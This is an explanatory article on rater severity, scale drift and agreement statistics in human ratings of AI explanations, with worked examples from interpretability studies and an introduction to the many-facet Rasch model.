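# Rater severity, scale drift and comparability in human judgments of AI explanations

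## How people rate AI explanations and why the scores are hard to compare

Human ratings of AI explanations are scores that people give to accounts of how an AI system behaves or what goes on inside it. Researchers collect them because asking people is the most direct way to check whether they can follow an explanation. A score depends on the explanation, the rater, the task and when the rating is made, so an average of 4.1 in one study may not mean the same as 4.1 in another. Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades, since two examiners can mark the same essay quite differently. They use *severity* for a rater's consistent tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same work, *leniency* for the opposite tendency, and *scale drift* for a change over time in the score that the same work receives. Studies of AI explanations seldom measure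 rater severity or scale drift.

### What people rate, and in what format

The term *explanation* covers any account of an AI system's behaviour or internals that a person has to judge. Some explanations concern a single output, such as the reasons a chatbot gives for its answer or a chart of the inputs that most influenced a prediction. Others concern the model's internal parts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features, ideally one concept each. Researchers then describe a feature with a short label or a set of images. Other explanations address mistakes. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used a program to identify a likely cause, such as a thin object or a reflective surface, for each patch of a photograph where a vision model misjudged distance.

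Rating formats also vary. Some 2024 studies of sparse autoencoder features had raters choose "yes", "maybe" or "no". In questionnaires, people usually rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and other studies use a slider from 0 to 100. Even two five-point scales can measure different things. In the user study in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), a 5 meant that all the concepts in an explanation fitted the images that activated a neuron, and a 1 meant that none did. On an agreement scale, a 5 means that the rater strongly agrees with a statement.

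A rating's *construct* is the property it is meant to measure. Clarity and faithfulness to the model are different constructs, because an explanation can be clear and still be wrong. A rater who sees only the explanation, with no evidence about the model, can judge its clarity but can hardly judge its faithfulness.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 100 features of a vision model and produced four images for each feature with each of three methods, MACO, DiffExplainer and their own EnergyDPS. Raters saw each set of four images in a two-by-two grid, without the method's name or the feature's number. They wrote a short description of the concept the images shared and scored how clearly it showed, as 1 (no visible concept), 2 (a vague hint), 3 (reasonably visible) or 4 (very clear). Four people and two AI models rated the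 images, with the following mean scores.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but the scores themselves depend on who did the rating. If one laboratory had used only the first human rater to score MACO, and another had used only the second to score EnergyDPS, the published means would have been 2.77 and 2.31. MACO would have looked better, even though both raters prefer EnergyDPS. Second place is less certain than first because it depends on how the human scores are averaged. Zhou and colleagues report pooled human means of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but a plain average of the four people's means gives 2.02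 and 1.79. Unequal numbers of scores per rater could explain the difference.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Many researchers write their own questions, but a standard questionnaire exists. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have just worked with an AI system and received explanations of it. The paper defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. Users rate, among other things, whether the explanation is understandable, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful to their goals, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system. Independent researchers use a separate "goodness" checklist to judge the explanation outside the context of its use.

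To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting to mark each of nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary. They used the votes to compute a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to +1 and has a customary minimum of 0.50. The ratio averaged 0.43 among participants with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists. This calculation was generous because it counted "useful" votes as well as "essential" ones. Many participants found the item about irrelevant details confusing, and the current version has eight items. Hoffman and colleagues also reported a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a questionnaire's items, of 0.86.

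The second step tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, but the evidence is very limited. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at one institute, rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but it seems safer to conclude only that these eight people tended to prefer a competent explanation to a deliberately poor one. Most studies need the scale to distinguish between two serious attempts at an explanation, which is harder.

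The alpha of 0.86 measures agreement between items, not between people, so it does not fill this gap. It can even be inflated if a rater lets one overall impression influence every answer (testing specialists call this *halo*), because the answers will then look highly consistent.

Researchers still use the scale. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave it to ten novices and ten machine-learning experts who had tried explanatory charts in a program for building models without coding. Alpha was 0.74. The median answer was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for the other six items. Novices rated the explanations somewhat more favourably than experts did (p = 0.082), and experts were more critical of their level of detail and completeness. The difference is uncertain with only twenty participants. If it is real, the overall scores depend on the mix of novices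 and experts as well as on the software, and a study with fifteen novices and five experts would probably have reported higher satisfaction with the same charts.

### What studies report about their raters

Most research on explainable AI doesn't test explanations with people, so it has no human ratings to compare. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers and preprints. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that pointed to tests with people. The team read these and found that 128 had run such a test, or 0.7% of the full collection.

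The figure is probably too low. Their search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common term for this kind of work. They also mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users, but point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors.

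Recent papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, tend to say more about their raters, but they use few of them. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two co-authors judged whether descriptions of sparse autoencoder features were plausible. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited three paid annotators at a university, who wrote descriptions of features and then predicted which new texts would activate the features. The table compares these two studies with those of Zhou and colleagues and Ali and colleagues.

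| Study | Human raters | Material | Hidden from raters | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 authors with experience in the field | 40 features, both raters on all | Automatic scores, the other rater's labels | Weighted kappa 0.841; 92.5% within one point |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 annotators with high-school-level English | 30 features, 450 predictions each | No blinding described | 97.3% match between people and an AI judge |
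| Zhou and colleagues | 4 people, plus 2 AI models | 100 features, three methods | Method name, feature number | Similarity of the written concepts |
| Ali and colleagues | 5 people, after 20 practice items | 300 image regions, all raters on all | The program's labels | Kappa 0.05 between the program and the raters' consensus |

The last column mixes different quantities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Liu and colleagues' 0.841 measures agreement between two people. Ali and colleagues' 0.05 compares a program's explanations with the joint verdict of five people, so it is a finding about the explanations, which named causes that people did not see. Ali and colleagues had set a separate minimum in advance for agreement among the raters. Jin and colleagues report how well each annotator matched the AI judge, which doesn't show how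 well the annotators matched one another.

High agreement between two people is also limited evidence. The two raters in Liu and colleagues worked on the same project, so we cannot infer from their agreement how outsiders would score. Liu and colleagues also chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high automatic scores, which makes agreement easier to reach than in a sample where most explanations are about equally good. They also report a rank correlation of 0.865, but this cannot detect differences in severity, because it would be the same if one rater had given every feature exactly one point less.

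Agreement within one point is weak evidence on its own. Raters who give almost only 3s and 4s will nearly always agree within a point, even if their scores hardly distinguish one explanation from another.

Some researchers do without human raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models to rate the coherence of features from 1 to 5, and their scores correlate at 0.74. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare features with concepts that people had already marked in images, so they need no new user study. But AI judges can also differ in their standards. When Liu and colleagues gave two language models the same evidence and five-point rules, the scores differed by 0.53 points on average.

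### A score as a sum of parts

A simple way to picture all this is to write a score as

score = quality − severity − task difficulty + noise.

Quality is what the study is meant to measure. Severity is how strictly a rater scores. Task difficulty covers anything that makes high scores harder to earn on one task than another, such as a stricter question or a more obscure feature. Noise is the remaining variation, such as a lapse of attention or an arbitrary choice between a 3 and a 4. Averaging over many explanations reduces noise but not severity, because a strict rater is strict on all of them. More raters help only if they come from the same *rater pool*, the group from which a study draws its raters, because adding more strict experts doesn't make their average score less strict.

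Differences in rater severity can reverse the order of two studies' mean scores, even when the studies are equally difficult and have enough ratings to make noise negligible. If the explanations have a true mean of 4.0 in the first study and 4.2 in the second, but the second study's raters score 0.6 lower than the first study's raters would, the raw means are 4.0 and 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. Nothing in either study would reveal the mistake, because the strict raters may agree with each other perfectly, and the same two means would appear if severity were equal and the second study's explanations were worse by 0.4.

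A gap of 0.6 is plausible. Averaged over the three methods, the most lenient rater in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave 2.48 and the strictest gave 2.04 on a four-point scale. That difference is about 15% of the scale's range, which is equivalent to 0.6 on a five-point scale. These are single raters, and the averages of larger groups should lie closer together if the groups come from the same pool.

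The sum is too simple for these data. If the third person differed from the first only in severity, the gap between them would be the same for every method, but the third person scored MACO 1.75 points lower and EnergyDPS 0.67 points higher. The sum also ignores the limits of the scale, since even a lenient rater cannot go above the top score. The many-facet Rasch model formalizes the same idea and deals with the second problem.

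Three kinds of comparison matter here. One is between rater pools, such as the novices and experts in the study by Abarca and colleagues. Safety work depends on this comparison whenever a developer's own staff find an explanation clear and an outside auditor has to rely on that explanation.

Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, which makes it hard to know which kinds of explanation are good enough to rely on. La Rosa and Gilpin had 100 participants rate the same three ways of explaining neurons in two vision models, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to tell bird species apart. On how well the concepts fitted the images, one method came last for the scene model (3.10) and first for the bird model (3.83). They suggest this is because its explanations of the bird model often contained the label "bird", which is nearly always correct and hard for non-experts to mark down,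 but does not help tell species apart. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI support for analysis and decisions and found many contradictory results, which they attribute to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

The third comparison is across time, and it may be the most pressing for safety. One purpose of explanations is to let people check systems they cannot otherwise follow, so developers need to know whether explanations still serve this purpose as models become more capable. Suppose explanations of last year's model averaged 4.0 and those of this year's model average 3.6. People may understand the newer model less well, or the developer may have hired stricter raters. More lenient raters would be more dangerous, because they could keep the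 average at 4.0 while understanding declines. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs both rounds to share some raters or some explanations.

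## Rater severity and how it differs from ordinary disagreement

When two people give the same explanation different scores, one of them may be stricter, but there are other possible reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Researchers can correct a strict rater's scores by adding points. Careless scores have to be averaged with many others, and averaging doesn't help if the raters have misunderstood the explanation.

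### Five ways in which raters go wrong

Eckes (2017) notes in *Rater effects*, an overview of research on educational and other tests, that researchers generally consider severity the most pervasive and harmful rater effect, and that it can be judged against a group of raters or against benchmark scores. To judge a rater against a group, we subtract the rater's score for each explanation from the average score all raters gave it, then average the differences over all explanations. A positive result means the rater is severe, and a negative one means the rater is lenient. In this table, rater B is severe by half a point and rater A is lenient by half a point.

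| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Comparing two raters' severity requires both to score the same explanations, because a rater with a low average may just have received worse ones. A difference in severity must also be consistent. If rater B always scores one point lower than rater A, adding a point to each of B's scores gives A's scores.

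*Random error* has no such pattern. Rater C scored the four explanations on Monday and again on Friday.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C, Monday | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Rater C, Friday | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

C's mean is the same as A's on both days, so C is no stricter than A. Averaging C's two scores for each explanation gives 2.5, 3, 4 and 4.5, which is already close to A's scores.

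*Inaccuracy* means that the scores do not follow the quality of the explanations. Random error is one cause, and *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997), a report on educational testing, treats accuracy and randomness as opposite ends of one continuum. But people can also be inaccurate in a repeatable way. Suppose tests on the model show that explanations 1 to 4 deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Explanation 1 is fluent but mostly wrong, explanation 4 is right but clumsy, and rater D likes fluent writing.

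| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater D, Monday | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Rater D, Friday | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

D is perfectly consistent from day to day and has the right mean. More ratings from D, or from people with the same taste, would only repeat the mistake.

*Centrality* is a tendency to use mostly the middle of the scale.

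| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |

E moves every score towards 3 and so hardly separates the explanations. E's mean is slightly below A's, which looks like mild severity, but E would look lenient on a batch of poor explanations. Eckes and Jin (2021) note that a widely used kind of rater model includes severity but not centrality, so analysts have to look for centrality separately.

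*Halo*, the influence of one overall impression on every score, only appears when people score several criteria.

| Explanation | Rater | Clarity | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Polished | F | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clumsy | A | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Clumsy | F | 2 | 2 | 2 |

F is generous to the polished explanation and harsh to the clumsy one, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct F's scores.

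Ratings of explanations show some sign of halo. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people and 14 language models rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements. One statement was that the explanation would help the rater notice wrong recommendations, and another was that the film was good and suited the rater's taste. The correlation between these two ratings was 0.61 higher among people than among the language models. Halo would produce this difference, but people may also have had sensible reasons to link the two.

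### Why severity is relative

B scores one point below A, but we can't tell from the scores whether B is too strict, A is too lenient, or both are off by half a point. The calculation above assigns half a point to each only because it uses the average of the two raters as its standard. If a third rater joined who gave 1, 1, 1 and 2, B would count as slightly lenient, even though B's scores stayed the same.

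It also follows that severity shared by all raters cannot be detected. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation* that adding the same constant to every rater's bias does not change any of a common family of reliability statistics. More elaborate rater models have the same limit. Using simulated ratings, Wolfe and Jiao conclude in *A Family of Rater Accuracy Models* that models without true scores can distinguish severity, centrality and inaccuracy, but may mislead when a tendency is widespread among the raters.

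A good outside standard solves the problem. In educational testing, the standard is usually a set of benchmark scores agreed on by experts, so severity is measured relative to those experts. For explanations, researchers sometimes have a firmer standard because they can know what the system actually did. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people rated five types of explanation, only one of which used the path through the data that had led to the recommendation. That type received the lowest average rating, 3.12. The highest, 3.63, went to explanations from a language model that had no information about the user's history or the path, and these tended to invent the user's preferences. Length may account for some of the gap, since the path-based explanations were the shortest and longer explanations generally scored higher. Still, comparing the raters with one another could not have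 shown that the type they rated highest had no factual basis.

### What agreement statistics measure

Most studies check their raters with an agreement statistic. In *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, Stemler (2004) separates *consensus* statistics, which measure whether raters give the same scores, from *consistency* statistics, which measure whether their scores rise and fall together. Severity lowers exact agreement but does not affect consistency. The next table applies six common statistics to raters A and B, before and after adding a point to each of B's scores.

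| Statistic | Original scores | B's scores plus one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 100% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa (unweighted) | −0.23 | 1 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.77 | 1 |

If a study reported only exact agreement, A and B would look very unreliable. The correlation alone would make them look interchangeable, and agreement within one point would not show the difference either, because B is exactly one point more severe than A.

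The last two rows are versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. Let E be the variance between explanations, S the variance between the raters' severities, and N the remaining variance. Then

absolute-agreement ICC = E / (E + S + N)

consistency ICC = E / (E + N).

For A and B, E is 1.67, S is 0.5 and N is 0, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77 and the consistency ICC is 1. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC clearly above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates that raters differ systematically.

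However, the size of an ICC does not measure severity. If A had given 3, 4, 3 and 4 and B had given 2, 3, 2 and 3, they would still be one point apart, but the absolute-agreement ICC would drop to 0.40 because the explanations would differ less. Similar explanations can also make agreement look better than it is. In one of Stemler's examples, two judges give 80 people a 0 or a 1 and agree on 96% of them, but their scores correlate at only 0.39 because nearly everyone gets a 0. He adds that on a four-point scale, it would be surprising if two judges' scores were within one point of each other less than 90% of the time.

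None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Two raters who shared D's taste for fluent writing would get perfect values on every row of the table. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) likewise concludes that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in the scoring of educational tests.

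### The Manifestation Unit ratings

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report unusually full reliability figures for their study of explanations and attribute their raters' poor agreement to severity. They built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as what a particular component encodes. The system stores statistics about each component in a structured record called a Manifestation Unit, looks up the relevant records, and has a language model write the answer. People rated its answers about two networks, one that generates faces and one that classifies small photographs, on seven criteria adapted from the work behind the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Each criterion used a five-point agreement scale.

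Chouman and colleagues sorted their raters into beginners, intermediates and experts. The raters made 315 evaluations for the face generator and 297 for the classifier. The main text mentions 15 raters, but the reliability tables list nine, which would mean 35 and 33 evaluations per person.

| Criterion | Generator: beginners | Intermediates | Experts | Classifier: beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
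|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.75 | 4.48 | 4.05 | 3.69 |
| Faithfulness | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.87 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 | 4.45 | 3.99 | 3.72 |
| Usefulness | 3.89 | 4.07 | 3.50 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| Specificity | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.05 | 4.42 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.16 | 3.98 | 3.55 | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 4.39 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
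| Overall | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Experts gave lower scores than beginners on every criterion, by 0.41 points overall for the generator and 0.65 for the classifier. The gap ranged from 0.18 for the specificity of answers about the generator to 0.83 for the trustworthiness of answers about the classifier. If experts were only more severe, the gap would be about the same on every criterion, so they may partly have been judging a different property.

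Chouman and colleagues regard the experts' stricter standards as appropriate. They also had two AI models, Claude-Opus and GPT-5.1, score the answers, and they call the models optimistic because their overall scores were 0.2 to 0.6 points above the human average. Supporting either judgment requires a standard independent of the raters. The closest thing to one is an automatic check, which found that more than 94% of answers to a separate set of questions quoted the stored statistics correctly. This result doesn't obviously favour the experts' correctness score of 3.63 over the beginners' 4.29, though an answer can quote every number correctly and still mislead.

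Agreement was very low on nearly every measure. The figures below are averages over the seven criteria, except for Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters ranked the items.

| Statistic | Face generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-agreement ICC, one rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, average of all raters | 0.377 | 0.353 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
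| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Agreement within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Kendall's W | 0.260 | 0.083 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is about 0 when agreement is at chance level. Chouman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the low figures come from systematic differences between expertise levels rather than random noise. They argue that the experts' lower scores reduce the ICC and alpha, that raters seldom differ by more than one point, and that raters agree on which criteria did best, as measured by Kendall's W.

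The agreement within one point is much weaker evidence than it looks, because most scores were high. An invented distribution of 2% 1s, 6% 2s, 18% 3s, 38% 4s and 36% 5s has a mean of 4.0, close to the reported averages of 4.01 and 4.05. Two raters who drew their scores at random from this distribution would agree exactly 31% of the time and within one point 74% of the time. The real raters agreed exactly 32% of the time and within one point 76 to 78% of the time. The reported kappas support this without an assumed distribution, since together with the exact agreement rate they imply that raters would agree exactly about 33% of the time by chance.

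The gap between experts and beginners is also too small to explain the low ICC. With the assumed shares, the total variance of the scores is 0.96. Two equally large groups whose means differ by half a point would contribute 0.25² = 0.0625, or about 6.5% of the total. The three reported group means give about 3% for the generator and 7% for the classifier, assuming equally large groups. Removing these contributions would raise the single-rater ICC from 0.066 to 0.068 for the generator and from 0.060 to 0.065 for the classifier.

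Kendall's W doesn't help either, because it measures agreement on the order of the criteria, not of the answers. Raters could all find the system more coherent than useful and still disagree about which answers were good. They agreed little even on the criteria. Nine random rankings would produce an average W of about 0.11, so the classifier's 0.083 is below chance level and the generator's 0.260 is modestly above it.

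Individual raters may still have differed in severity much more than the three groups did, and the published figures contain a clue. If alpha treats the steps of the scale as equal, it is nearly the same as a third kind of ICC, the one-way ICC, which ignores who gave which score. Liljequist and colleagues show that differences in severity push this below the absolute-agreement ICC. With k raters it is approximately

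one-way ICC = (E − S/k) / (E + S + N − S/k).

With nine raters and the reported values, the severity share S is about 41% of the total variance for the generator and 62% for the classifier. These estimates are rough because alpha may have used a different distance between scores and the inputs are averages over seven criteria. If they are about right, the raters did differ greatly in severity, as the paper claims, but mostly within the expertise groups or because of who happened to be in each group. Randomly dividing nine such raters into three groups of three would often produce gaps of half a point.

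Correcting for severity would still leave the ratings unreliable. By the same estimate, the consistency ICC is about 0.11 for the generator and 0.16 for the classifier, and the convention cited in the paper treats anything under 0.40 as poor. So the raters seem to have agreed little on how to rank the answers, as well as on how to use the scale. Carelessness is one possible reason. Another is that the answers, which all came from one system, were about equally good, leaving little difference to rank.

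A consistency ICC calculated from the individual ratings would settle most of this. A value of 0.6, next to an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.06, would show that Chouman and colleagues are largely right, while a value near 0.1 would confirm that the raters hardly agreed on which answers were better. Fitting a rater model could also settle the question, and would estimate how strict each person was. Including some deliberately poor answers would show whether the raters could tell good answers from bad ones at all.

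### Shared order in two other studies

In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) also claim that people disagree about absolute scores but agree about relative quality. Seven specialists rated explanations of decisions by automatic controllers, for example in greenhouses, and alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The researchers base their claim of agreement on pairwise comparisons, in which between 62% and 71% of the specialists' choices favoured the new method over two older ones. This shows an overall preference, but not much agreement. If the preference was equally strong in every case, two specialists would make the same choice only 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

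Wardatzky and colleagues directly measured how similarly raters ranked the explanations, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 14 language models had low alphas, at most 0.30, but an average tau of 0.66 between pairs of models. Some models gave higher scores throughout than others but ranked the explanations fairly similarly, as differences in severity would produce. The people had alphas between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the type of explanation, and average taus of only 0.08 to 0.24. Each person rated 8 of 20 explanations, so two people had about three in common, and the tau for any single pair is very unreliable. However, the averages cover many pairs and are low for all five types. Severity can account for much of the disagreement among the language models, but it would leave most of the disagreement among people unexplained.

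## The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model keeps the simple sum of quality, severity and difficulty but uses it to predict the log-odds of a higher score, which have no upper or lower limit, unlike the score itself. John Michael Linacre set out the model in 1989, and examiners in language testing and medicine have used it since. A *facet* is any source of variation that the model treats separately, such as the explanation, the criterion or the rater. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from educational testing, so the real data below are from exams and the examples about explanations are invented.

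### From yes or no to a rating scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for test questions that people get right or wrong. It works equally well for an explanation that a rater accepts or rejects on some criterion. If P is the probability that the rater accepts it, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ.

Here θ (theta) is the explanation's quality and δ (delta) is the criterion's difficulty. P / (1 − P) is the odds of acceptance, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The model's unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. An explanation has a 50% chance of acceptance when its quality equals the criterion's difficulty, 73% when its quality is one logit higher, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. Each extra logit adds less because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

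David Andrich extended the model to ordered categories in 1978. He treated a rating scale as a series of steps and compared each category with the one below it:

log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = θ − δ − τ_k.

The threshold τ_k (tau) is the point at which a score of k becomes as likely as a score of k − 1. The distance between thresholds can vary, so moving from 2 to 3 may take much more improvement than moving from 3 to 4.

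Linacre then subtracted one more term, the rater's severity ρ (rho):

log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

A severe rater has a positive ρ, which lowers the odds of every step by the same factor. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, Linacre's note for users of his Facets program, describes each rater as an independent expert with a particular degree of leniency or severity.

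### What one logit of severity costs

Suppose two raters score an explanation with θ = 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0, using a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. The lenient rater has a severity of −0.5 and the severe rater a severity of +0.5.

For the lenient rater, θ − δ − ρ is 1.5, so the log odds of the three steps are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. We give a score of 0 the weight 1 and multiply by the odds at each step, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 the weights e^2.5 = 12.2, e^4 = 54.6 and e^4.5 = 90.0. Dividing each weight by the total of 157.8 gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. The same calculation for the severe rater gives the second row.

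| Rater | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 2.48 |
| Severe (+0.5) | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 1.88 |

The severe rater's expected score is 0.60 points lower. For explanations of other quality, the same two raters differ by other amounts.

| Quality θ | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
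| 0 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.88 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.48 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The severe rater's scores are the lenient rater's scores shifted down one row, because adding one logit of severity has the same effect as subtracting one logit of quality.

Adding a fixed number of points to the severe rater's scores can't correct this. If researchers measured the gap on middling explanations and added 0.77 to all of that rater's scores, an excellent explanation would go from 2.79 to 3.56, which is off the scale. If they measured it on excellent explanations, they would find almost no gap, and their correction would leave most of the gap on weaker explanations. The second mistake is easy to make because ratings of explanations often bunch near the top, as in the study by Chouman and colleagues.

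Under the model, the severity gap between two raters can grow or shrink but can't reverse, so giving each rater a single severity value can't explain the reversal between the first and third raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

### How estimation separates quality from severity

We never observe quality or severity directly, only scores that mix them. The two-category model shows most simply how they come apart. Suppose raters A and B both judge the same explanations. For any one explanation, compare the probability that only A accepts it with the probability that only B does:

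P(only A accepts) / P(only B accepts) = e^(θ − δ − ρ_A) / e^(θ − δ − ρ_B) = e^(ρ_B − ρ_A).

Quality and difficulty cancel, so the ratio is the same for good and bad explanations. If A and B disagree on 40 explanations and A accepts 30 of them, the ratio is 30 to 10, or 3, and B is more severe by log 3, or about 1.1 logits. Explanations that both accept or both reject don't help estimate the difference.

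*Item response models for human ratings*, a review by Robitzsch and Steinfeld (2018), describes a general version of this approach. This version needs no assumption about how quality is distributed, but it becomes laborious when different raters score different explanations. Facets instead estimates all the parameters together, adjusting them until each explanation's and each rater's expected total matches the total in the data. Robitzsch and Steinfeld warn that this introduces some bias because each new explanation adds another unknown, though corrections exist. An explanation that gets the top score from all its raters has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always fits better.

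The estimates also need a fixed origin. Adding one logit to every θ and every ρ changes no prediction, so the data do not determine where zero lies. Analysts usually set the average severity and the average difficulty to zero and make the thresholds sum to zero. θ then represents quality as the average rater in the data would judge it.

This convention limits comparisons between studies. If one laboratory uses strict experts and another uses lenient novices, and they fit the model separately, each will set its own raters' average severity to zero. A θ of 1 will then mean different things in the two studies, just as an average of 4.1 did. The model can put both sets of scores on one scale only if the studies share raters, explanations or some other fixed point.

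### The model applied to a writing exam

Eckes works through a full analysis in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). In an exam of German as a foreign language, 18 trained specialists scored essays by 307 people on three criteria, using four levels coded from 2 to 5. Two specialists scored each essay. To connect the data, one specialist scored only extra copies of essays, two from each of the other 17 specialists.

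Despite the training, the raters' severity ranged over 4.64 logits, about a third of the range of the writers' estimated proficiency. Eckes converts the estimates back into points as *fair averages*, the scores we would expect from a rater of average severity. (In the example above, an explanation with θ = 1 has a fair average of 2.22.) He also calculates the score each rater would give an average essay. The strictest rater would give 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23, a difference of more than one level.

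One writer happened to get the two strictest raters. The writer's raw average of 4.33 meant level 4, but the fair average of 4.84 meant level 5. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 writers, or 17%. Severity can therefore affect decisions, but Eckes had no outside standard to check whether the new levels were more accurate.

The adjustment matters here because different writers had different raters. When every rater scores every explanation on every criterion, explanations with the same total always receive the same θ, so the model cannot change their order. In the study by Liu and colleagues, both raters scored all 40 features, so a plain average would order them just as well.

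### Diagnostics

Analysts check each rater by comparing the rater's scores with those the model predicts. They divide each difference by its predicted standard deviation to get a standardized residual. *Outfit* is the average of the squared residuals. *Infit* is the same average with more weight on scores with a larger predicted variance. Both should be about 1. A higher value means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and a lower value means they are more regular.

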